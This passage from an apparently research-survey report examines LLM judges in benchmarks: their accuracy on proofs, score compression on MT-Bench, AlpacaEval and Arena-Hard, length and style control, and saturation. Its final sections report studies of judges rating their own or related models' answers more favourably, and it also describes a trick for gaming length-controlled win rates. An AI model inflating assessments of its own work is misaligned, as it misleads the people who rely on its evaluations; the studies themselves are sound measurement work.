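| Judge | $p$ | $q$ | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

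Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the valid proofs but also 62% of the faulty ones. At those rates, a 20-point difference between two candidates' true scores would shrink to about 7 points. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the difference would shrink to about 10 points, but GPT-5.5 rejected so many valid proofs that a perfect candidate would score only 79%.

Judges probably do better on ordinary proofs than either figure suggests. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a smaller judge's verdicts varied between runs, and left out those that were easy for it. They also counted a proof as incorrect even if its only error was small and repairable, so some of the missed errors may not have mattered much.

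In the error analysis, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 faulty proofs. In 74 of them the fault was in the reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument, and in 25 it was structural, such as an incomplete argument. Spotting these faults usually requires looking at the argument as a whole. In 94 of the 95 cases where GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, it was too strict, treating a conventional omission, an equivalent wording or a choice of notation as a real error.

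For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians spend over 500 hours grading every step of 200 olympiad-level solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Weaker judges marked nearly every step correct. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the fully correct solutions and about 80% of the flawed ones. GPT-5, released later the same year, did far better, accepting over 85% of the correct solutions and rejecting over 85% of the flawed ones.

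GPT-4.1 is still HealthBench's judge. The result on olympiad proofs shows how lenient a judge can become when it can't follow the argument. It doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 passes 80% of bad medical answers, because checking an answer against a list of criteria is much easier than checking a proof.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computing, but multiplying them to check the result takes almost none. Mathematical proofs can also be easy to check if they are written in a suitable form. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Lean would reject step 5 of the circle proof unless it came with a proof that a shortest curve exists. The drawback is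 that whoever writes the proof must spell out every detail.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) suggests that false claims are easy to detect if they break a rule of syntax or arithmetic, or contradict cited evidence, a formal specification or a well-documented fact. It also suggests that detecting other false claims takes essentially the same expertise as producing the right answer.

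Li and colleagues found a similar divide when they compared JEV, a cheap judge, with GPT-6 Astra. JEV came within about two points of Astra when the text itself showed the verdict, as when checking an answer against a supplied passage. It trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles, where a judge has to work something out. The same divide appeared within programming. Both judges scored 99% to 100% when the bug was visible in the text, but JEV was 21 points behind on contest programs, where they had to trace what the code would do.

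A better judge may not help much when it has nothing to check an answer against. On 200 general responses that people had labelled for made-up content, GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels 56% of the time, close to chance, while reporting an average confidence of 96%. When it judged summaries and had the source documents to check them against, it agreed 69% of the time. The two sets of texts differ in other ways, and some of the labels may be wrong, but the high confidence is still worrying.

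Tan and colleagues asked models to answer the JudgeBench questions themselves and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges. Each cell below gives the percentage solved, then the percentage judged correctly.

| Subject | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 49 / 51 | 61 / 62 | 33 / 49 |
| Reasoning | 53 / 54 | 62 / 66 | 43 / 43 |
| Mathematics | 59 / 75 | 61 / 66 | 38 / 64 |
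| Coding | 74 / 60 | 88 / 64 | 64 / 26 |
| All | 55 / 57 | 65 / 64 | 40 / 47 |

Overall, judging was about as hard as solving, even though a judge only had to choose between two answers. Mathematics was easier to judge and programming harder. Software is among the easiest things to check when the checker can run it against tests, but these judges could only read the programs.

Checking worked better on the olympiad solutions, where Claude Sonnet 4 could recognise many bad proofs of theorems that it could rarely prove. It produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, or about 6%. Yet when it judged whole solutions, the average of its true positive and true negative rates was 78%, where guessing would give 50%.

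The familiar argument that a judge need not be as good as the candidate holds best when a rule, a source or a program can show whether the answer is right. It is weakest when the error is an omission, or when the judge would have to solve the problem to notice the error.

### Do better solvers make better judges?

Picking one of the best available models as the judge assumes that models that answer well also judge well. Studies disagree about whether this is true, partly because they compare different things.

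Across whole datasets, solving and judging ability mostly rise together. Each model's overall scores for the two are close in the table above. Zhou and colleagues found a nearly straight-line relationship across 15 models, but it depended on the difficulty of the problems. Better solvers were steadily better judges on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems judging accuracy levelled off at around 65%, however good the judge was at solving.

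*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges question by question. The judges answered questions from seven datasets, then marked weaker models' answers to the same questions. Every judge marked more accurately on questions it had answered correctly itself, but this doesn't by itself show that judges use their own knowledge. They also marked too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. Judges and weaker models both tend to answer easy questions correctly, and a judge that accepts too many answers will usually accept those right ones whether or not it uses its own knowledge.

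To remove this effect, they recorded three yes-or-no facts for each question: whether the judge answered it correctly ($G$), whether its verdict was correct ($J$), and whether the candidate's answer was correct ($A$). The partial correlation between $G$ and $J$ is what remains after allowing for $A$:

$$r_{GJ\cdot A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

For example, if $r_{GA}$ is 0.4 and $r_{JA}$ is 0.5, the candidate's correctness alone would produce a correlation of 0.2 between answering and judging. If the observed correlation is also 0.2, the partial correlation is zero. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset reported in detail, and it never reached 0.5.

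Correlations between yes-or-no variables tend to be low when one outcome is much more common than the other, as on the grade-school problems that the best judges almost always solved. The weak correlation still fits how judges handled individual wrong answers. On college-level exam questions that the judge had answered correctly and the candidate had not, even strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only around 60%. Like GPT-4 with the bookshop problem, they sometimes accepted a wrong answer even though they could find the right one on their own.

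Other evidence suggests that a judge's own ability matters more than this. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that judges' performance differed significantly depending on whether they could answer the question themselves.

Kong and colleagues distinguish between rejecting faulty proofs and accepting valid ones, which may explain part of the conflict. They tested 11 models on 31 doctoral-level problems, having each model write proofs and judge 91 existing ones. The rank correlation between proving and judging was 0.78 for rejecting faulty proofs and −0.49 for accepting valid ones. The better provers tended to be stricter, which helped them catch errors but also led them to reject good work. Combining the two kinds of verdict hides most of this relationship, and the correlation with overall judging was only 0.21. With so few models, the exact figures are uncertain,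 but the contrast between them is large.

Judging can also improve separately from proving. A 35-billion-parameter model that wrote valid proofs for only 17% of the doctoral-level problems became a better judge than GPT-5.5 after training on about 2,000 expert annotations and some repaired proofs. Even with a single pass over each proof, its verdicts reached a balanced F1 of 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The test covered just 94 proofs, and the new judge may have trained on other proofs of the same problems, so its advantage might not carry over to new mathematics.

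These results are largely compatible. A stronger model is usually a better judge on average, but a model that can answer a particular question may still misjudge someone else's answer to it. For a benchmark that keeps the same judge for years, the judge's accuracy on problems it can't solve matters most, and a good average is weak evidence of that accuracy.

### Errors outside the judge's knowledge

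Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, a paper about search and retrieval systems, that a judge can separate systems only along dimensions it knows enough to recognise as relevant. As systems get better at everything the judge would check, it becomes less able to tell the best ones apart, even if they still differ in quality. This limit applies whether or not the judge is related to the systems it grades.

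For example, suppose one candidate writes the flawed version of the circle proof, and a better candidate adds the missing proof that a shortest curve exists. A judge that doesn't recognise the gap gives both full marks, so the better candidate scores no higher even though it has learned something important.

GPT-4.1's leniency towards flawed olympiad solutions is consistent with such a limit. But lack of knowledge can't explain every missed error. Only 2 of GPT-5.5's own 94 failed proofs had structural errors, yet it accepted 25 proofs by other models that had them. Presumably it knows what a complete argument looks like but doesn't always apply that knowledge when it reads another model's proof. A judge may therefore stop distinguishing between candidates well before it reaches the limit of what it knows.

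Dietz offers the argument as a claim to test and reports no experiment. She proposes testing it by building model judges into a set of systems to improve them, then checking whether the grading judge can still tell the better systems from the best.

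## Why do top models' scores bunch together on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard?

In mid-2023 GPT-4 led MT-Bench by more than a point out of 10. By March 2025, three leading systems were within 2.3 percentage points of each other on Arena-Hard, a newer and harder benchmark. A judge that misses the differences between good answers could cause this. The way a benchmark turns verdicts into a score can also bunch scores together, even when every verdict is right.

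### From verdicts to a score

An MT-Bench score is the average of 160 grades from 1 to 10, one for each turn of its 80 two-turn questions.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers and a judge based on the same model compares them with the candidate model's. The judge returns a probability that the candidate's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities. A candidate that the judge slightly prefers every time, with probability 0.6, therefore scores 60%, the same as one that clearly wins 60% of the comparisons and clearly loses the rest.

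*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts. The researchers started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 Turbo rated the prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and the researchers sampled the 500 from topics with high ratings.

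A candidate's score is its win rate against a baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge first writes its own solution, then rates the two models' answers on a five-level scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It judges each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 verdicts per candidate. Heavy losses count more than narrow ones. If a heavy loss counted as three narrow ones, for example, a candidate with six narrow wins and four heavy losses would score 6/(6 + 12), or 33%, instead of 60%.

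### Top scores from 2023 to 2025

The scores below for models released from May 2024 onwards come from *HelpSteer3*, an Nvidia paper by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025). The last row shows their own system, in which one model drafts answers, a second criticises them and a third edits them.

| Model | Date | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8.99 | 35.3% | 50% (baseline) |
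| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 8.74 | 57.5% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 8.81 | 52.4% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 8.49 | 39.3% | 69.3% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | – | – | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | October 2024 | 8.98 | 57.6% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | – | – | 92.3% |
| Nvidia's three-model system | March 2025 | – | – | 92.7% |

GPT-4's 8.99 on MT-Bench came from a different judge than the scores below it, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 was better than GPT-4o. The gaps between models from the same year are still informative. In 2023, GPT-4 led the runner-up, GPT-3.5, by 1.05 points, while the four 2024 models with MT-Bench scores are all within half a point of each other.

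On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o scored 29 points above the baseline, o1-preview 11 points above GPT-4o, and DeepSeek R1 2 points above o1-preview. Nvidia's system scored 92.7%, and its 95% confidence interval (91.5% to 93.6%) overlaps with o1-preview's (89.3% to 91.7%). Models have improved greatly since then, but scores can't exceed 100%, so no later model can beat Nvidia's system by more than 7.3 points.

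AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are still used in research on small models. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports both for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before the new training, the smallest of these scored between 14% and 34%, leaving plenty of room to improve. MT-Bench now seems to be used at least as much to test judges against its human votes as to test candidate models. The evaluation software that Lushtaku and colleagues released in 2026 still supports all three benchmarks.

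### The top of the scale

The highest possible score on MT-Bench is 10. GPT-4 averaged 8.99 with the original judge, so a later model could beat it by at most 1.01 points, which is less than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. Early models had far more room to improve. LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations, scored 6.39.

Li, Chiang and colleagues measured how well each benchmark could tell models apart. They computed a 95% confidence interval for the score of each of 20 models and counted the pairs whose intervals didn't overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the 190 pairs, AlpacaEval 83.2% and Arena-Hard 87.4%.

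The limited scale is only part of the reason. Arena-Hard has more than six times as many prompts as MT-Bench has questions, which alone would make its confidence intervals about two and a half times narrower. The choice of prompts also matters. In another test with the same judge, 250 prompts selected for quality separated 86.7% of model pairs, compared with 75.6% for 250 random prompts from the same collection of conversations.

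Harder questions remove this kind of bunching, at least until models get good at those too. Replacing grades with comparisons between models can also bring out subtler differences, but the choice of opponent introduces another limit.

### An ageing baseline

Chatbot Arena converts its votes into Elo points, a rating system from chess. If a model is $d$ points ahead of its opponent, its expected win rate is

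$$w = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The table applies this to a candidate that keeps improving relative to a fixed baseline. In the last column, the judge reverses 10% of its verdicts at random.

| Lead over the baseline (Elo points) | Win rate, perfect judge | Win rate, 10% of verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 76% | 71% |
| 400 | 91% | 83% |
| 600 | 97% | 88% |
| 800 | 99% | 89% |

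With a perfect judge, a model's first 200 Elo points of lead over the baseline add 26 percentage points to its win rate, the next 200 add 15, the third 200 add 6 and the fourth 200 add 2. Two models that lead the baseline by 400 and 600 points would score 91% and 97%, even though the better one would win 76% of direct comparisons between them.

This makes differences both smaller and harder to measure. When a candidate beats the baseline 91% of the time, most comparisons have a predictable result and add little information. Measuring its Elo lead with the same precision then takes three times as many comparisons as for a candidate level with the baseline. At a 97% win rate, it takes more than eight times as many.

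Applying the formula to the Arena-Hard scores above gives GPT-4o a lead of about 230 Elo points over the baseline, o1-preview 390 and DeepSeek R1 430. These figures are approximate because Arena-Hard gives some verdicts extra weight. DeepSeek R1's gain over o1-preview was about a sixth of o1-preview's gain over GPT-4o in percentage points, and about a quarter in Elo points. The old baseline therefore explains some of the bunching, but on these figures most of it must have another cause. DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview may have been similar in quality, or the judge may have missed some of the difference.

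The remedy is a newer baseline that is close to the candidates in strength, but every older model must then be compared with it before its score is comparable again. Dubois and colleagues found a substitute that needs no new comparisons. The statistical model behind their leaderboard can predict what every win rate would be with any other model as the baseline. This can spread the top scores out again, but it adds no new information because the predictions rest on the old comparisons, so the uncertainty grows along with the gaps between scores.

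Comparing models with several opponents may separate them better than comparing them with only one. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports that Chatbot Arena, which compares each model with many opponents, separated every pair of models tested, while Arena-Hard separated 80% and AlpacaEval 73%. The variety of opponents may be one reason, but Chatbot Arena also had many more votes.

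### Wrong verdicts

A judge that reverses 10% of its verdicts has $p = q = 0.9$, so the highest possible win rate is 90% and all gaps between win rates shrink by a fifth. The gap between models that lead the baseline by 400 and 600 rating points falls from 6.0 percentage points to 4.8. In this example the old baseline compresses the scores much more than the judge does, since the 6.0-point gap would be 26 points if the baseline were as strong as the weaker model.

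Converting the scores back into Elo points magnifies the effect of the judge's errors. A model with a true lead of 600 points but a score of 88% appears to lead by only about 340.

Arena-Hard's judge can't be reversing one verdict in ten at random, because that would cap scores at 90%, and some models score over 92%. Judges make fewer mistakes when one model is much better than the other, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench. A newer baseline therefore has another drawback, because it gives the judge harder comparisons, on which it makes more mistakes.

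Using a baseline close to the candidates would probably still help even if the judge then got 30% of verdicts wrong. A candidate level with the baseline would score 50%, and one 200 Elo points ahead would score about 60%. That gap of 10 percentage points is larger than the 6 that a perfect judge would report if the baseline were 400 Elo points behind the weaker candidate.

Running the judge several times on each question can sometimes raise the ceiling, but adding more questions can't. If the judge's errors are independent from one run to the next, taking the majority of three verdicts reduces an error rate of 10% to 2.8%, which raises the ceiling to about 97%. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, only a better judge will help.

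### Differences that the judge doesn't notice

Random errors shrink the measured gap between two models. If the judge doesn't detect what separates them, as when it misses the flaw in the circle proof, the gap can disappear completely, and a newer baseline or repeated verdicts won't restore it.

Top models may also get similar scores because their answers are equally good. Wang and colleagues class AlpacaEval's prompts as easy. One asks how the US states got their names, which two strong models may answer equally well. GPT-4o and Nemotron scored 57.5% and 57.6% on AlpacaEval, and at that level neither the scale's upper limit nor the baseline's age could have narrowed the gap much. On Arena-Hard's harder prompts, they were almost six points apart. We can't tell from the scores whether their answers to the easy questions were about equally good or the judge missed the difference.

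*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover differences that existing scores had missed. For each of four benchmarks, it took eight strong models with nearly tied scores and entered their existing answers in a knockout tournament. In each match, a language model compared two answers using fixed principles and a checklist, and another model made the checklist more specific after each round.

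One task was to write a function that accepts only integers. An early checklist item was whether the program handled "spec details not directly tested". Later items were more concrete, such as whether the program checked all three inputs and whether it rejected 3.0, a whole number that the programming language doesn't store as an integer. The judge could separate the programs only with the concrete items. So a judge may fail to look for a difference it can recognise, and a better checklist can fix that. If it lacks the knowledge to recognise the difference, it needs outside help, such as a test that runs the program.

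The tournament used about 12 requests per task instead of 28, and its rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with those from comparing every pair of answers. This shows that the tournament closely approximates the full comparison, but not that its rankings are right, because a language model judged both. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the full comparison's rankings had a correlation of −0.57 with the original scores. With eight nearly tied models, this may be chance, but the judge may also have rewarded something other than correct answers.

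A judging method can easily spread scores out without ranking the models correctly. When the judge ranked all eight answers at once, scores on a programming benchmark spread almost ten times as widely as under the original metric, compared with about twice as widely under the tournament. But the resulting ranking was much further from the full comparison's. Li, Chiang and colleagues saw something similar when they tried different judges on Arena-Hard. Llama 3 70B separated 81.6% of the model pairs, nearly as many as GPT-4 Turbo's 87.4%. They also scored how well each judge's ranking matched Chatbot Arena's, adding a point for each pair that both separated in the same order and subtracting one for each pair that they separated in opposite orders. GPT-4 Turbo got 90.9% of the maximum and Llama 3 70B only 65.6%.

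### Length control on AlpacaEval

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a wordy model can score close to a better one, or even above it. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's baseline, to answer in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own normal answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the candidate's answers had been as long as the baseline's. It starts by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

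$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = \text{model} + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{sd}}\right) + \text{instruction}$$

The model term is the candidate's general strength relative to the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In the middle term, $\Delta\text{length}$ is how much longer the candidate's answer is, sd is the standard deviation of these differences, and $\phi$ is the effect of length on the judge's preference. Because tanh levels off, extra length has little further effect once an answer is much longer. After the regression is fitted, the length term is set to zero and the win rate is recalculated.

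With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. The correction also changed the March 2024 leaderboard a lot. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. An open model built on Mistral, which gave some of the longest answers and had ranked ahead of Claude 3 Opus, fell from second place to tenth.

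The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not strong (p = 0.07). High correlations are also easier to get when some models are much better than others. Lushtaku and colleagues tested ordinary prompted judges on 20 strong, closely matched models and found correlations of only 0.67 to 0.78, with wide margins of error.

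Length control also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's answers to a few characters except where they were clearly better than the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a much higher win rate at equal length. In a test of this trick, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A safeguard that limits the estimated effect of length reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

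### Style control on Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard's style control works similarly, but its statistical model includes differences between the answers in formatting (the density of headers, bold text and lists) as well as length.

Li, Chiang and colleagues tested style control by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style. Asking for more detail raised its score from 44.5% to 53.5%, but with style control the detailed version scored 39.8% and the normal one 41.7%. Across all five versions, style control reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 16 points to 7. However, it put the version with extra formatting almost 7 points below the normal one, though the two had scored about the same without it.

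Style control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.949 to 0.986. The human ranking in this comparison was also adjusted for style, so 0.986 measures how well the judge and voters agree after controlling for length and formatting. The judge may predict people's actual votes less well.

Both adjustments mainly put models in a more plausible order, by removing an advantage that some gained from long or heavily formatted answers. They don't remove the causes of bunching at the top. Style control slightly reduced the share of model pairs that Arena-Hard could separate, from 87.4% to 86.8%.

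### When is a benchmark saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* if its scores can't reliably distinguish the top models and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, it calls the benchmark *stagnated*, because better models may spread the scores out again.

They measure score compression with the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, divided by the standard error of that gap:

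$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}$$

If the gap is small compared with the random error, $R$ is near 0 and the index is near 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error was 3.4 points, so $R$ was 0.30 and the index was 0.92.

Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of these had at least 0.9. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the simple trend with age wasn't statistically significant. Open-ended benchmarks were no less saturated than those with fixed answer options. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference either, but only four benchmarks had private questions.

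The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a benchmark with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so MATH-500 counted as having about 22. With all 500 questions, its standard error would be 0.7 points and its index 0.14, which they would class as low. When they used the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation class, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

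The index treats the highest score so far as the ceiling, so it also can't show whether the judge or the questions cause the bunching. LiveBench, which regularly gets new questions, had an index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation. They included Arena-Hard among their 60 benchmarks, but they designed their error estimates for scores such as accuracy and note that scores from judges need separate estimates.

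## Do judges favour their own answers and those of related models?

GPT-4 judged the answers for the first MT-Bench table and also ranked first in it. It may have written the best answers, but it may also have rated its own answers more highly than they deserved, a bias researchers call *self-preference*. If it also overrated answers from GPT-3.5, an older model from the same developer, that would be *family preference*.

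These cases all look alike on a leaderboard, because the judge and its related models score well in each. To tell them apart, a study has to establish how good the answers actually are, or at least have different judges score the same answers.

### One family's numbers, read two ways

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows why family preference can't be tested by checking whether a judge supports its own model family more than others. The study used four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and had a judge from each family compare answers from every pair of families. With 194 prompts, six pairs, two answer orders and four judges, there were 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the experiment measures only family preference.

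In each comparison, the answer the judge prefers gets one point. Both answers get half a point if the judge declares a tie or picks a different answer when their order is swapped. A judge's support for a model family is the average number of points it gives that family's answers per comparison, and each judge's support for the four families must average 0.5. The table gives the figures for Qwen and Yi.

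| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support from its own family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| That judge's average support for the other three families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Average support from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Difference between candidates (first row minus second) | +0.160 | −0.004 |
| Difference between judges (first row minus third) | +0.076 | +0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. Without that comparison, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks impartial, because the Llama, Gemma and Yi judges also gave Qwen's answers high support, while the Llama, Gemma and Qwen judges gave Yi's answers low support.

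The algebra shows what went wrong. Write judge $j$'s support for family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + s_c + g_{jc}$$

where $s_c$ is the family's general strength and $g_{jc}$ is this judge's particular liking for it. For a family $f$ in a panel of four, the difference between candidates works out at $\tfrac43(s_f+g_{ff})$, and the difference between judges at $\tfrac43\,g_{ff}$. The first measure therefore includes the family's strength, which accounts for 0.084 of Qwen's 0.160. Across the four families, it had a correlation of 0.95 with strength. The second measure had a correlation of −0.24.

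Measured the second way, every family scored higher with its own judge than with the other families' judges. The gap was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 each for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma, or 6.7 overall. Part of the gap arises because the other judges favour their own families too, which lowers the scores they give everyone else. If all four judges favour their own families equally, about 5 of the 6.7 points come from the family's own judge and the rest from the other judges.

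Even with the same answers, judges can disagree about quality, and the Gemma judge may be detecting real merits in Gemma's answers that the other judges miss. To test this, Awuni and colleagues had people compare some of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. On 248 comparisons where two annotators agreed, adjusting for the human verdict left the family effect almost unchanged. But the two annotators agreed only 66.5% of the time, so this test could have missed smaller differences in quality.

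The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The judges picked different winners on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and the Gemma judge did so on 78.8%. Counting these pairs as ties hides any preference in them. The lift was 21.1 points on the remaining pairs, but this is not a better estimate, because judges less affected by order contribute more of those pairs. Without the Qwen judge, the overall lift falls from 6.7 points to 3.7.

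### Newer judges on their own answers

Those judges date from 2024. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested much newer ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising physicians. Each model was then given the eight answers to every question, in random order and without model names, and ranked them.

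The table compares the average place each judge gave its own answers with the average place the other seven judges gave them. The two middle columns are calculated from the published win rates and lifts.

| Judge | Own answer beats a rival's | Place from itself | Place from the others | Lift in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
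| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers best and the two Qwen models' answers worst, so win rates alone would wrongly suggest that Opus was the most biased judge and that the Qwen models were biased against themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself the most, usually ranking its own answer first or second while the others ranked it in the middle.

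Scores out of five gave a different result. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of its rivals' answers. A strict judge can give its own answers low scores and other models' answers even lower ones. Comparing judges' scores for the same answer controls for the answer's quality but not for each judge's strictness. Using ranks instead of scores removes the effect of strictness.

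The study also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so Ansari and colleagues don't treat it as separate evidence of family preference. But if judges didn't favour the other model in their family, an equally weighted average would be only about half as large.

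Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study came out, so GPT-5.6 Sol could be right about its own answers and the other seven judges wrong. But it is hard to believe that the same is true of all eight judges, since they can't all be underrated.

### Are stronger judges fairer?

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges become more impartial as they improve, using 20 models and 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer out of 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with others whose scores were within 0.25 points.

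Yang and colleagues measured self-preference by counting how often a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders and subtracting a baseline. The baseline was how often the model chose a given answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no clear bias.

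A model's ability to recognise the better answer made little difference to how much it favoured itself. Thirteen of the models could pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. Six of these favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three fell in between. Two versions of the same model line can also differ widely. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were equally good at picking the better answer, but the first favoured itself by 2.4 points and the second by 22.6.

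Matching answers by score may distort these figures. The two scoring models make mistakes, so when a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer get the same score, the strong model's is probably a little better. That would make strong judges look biased towards their own answers and weak judges against theirs. That effect may explain some of the negative results for small models, but not the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers scored well.

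The medical study found no simple link with ability either. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers by a wide margin but had only the fourth-largest lift. Benchmark makers therefore can't assume that the strongest available model will be the fairest judge, or that a judge's bias will carry over from an earlier version.

### Tests against exact checks

If a program can check whether an answer is right, other judges' opinions aren't needed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve judges to read programs and say whether each would pass particular tests. The study used 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and running the programs showed which tests they passed.

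They measured how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures compared with those of unrelated models. With $q$ as the judge's true negative rate, this is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1-q_{\text{own}}}{1-q_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The two Claude judges had ratios of 1.7 and 1.8, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had 6.0, and GPT-5 had 20.2.

GPT-5's ratio would affect a score less than its size suggests. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so both kinds of mistake that the ratio compares were uncommon overall. Suppose a judge passes 20% of its own failures and 1% of everyone else's. If its own programs fail 10% of the tests, the judge overstates its own score by only 2 points.

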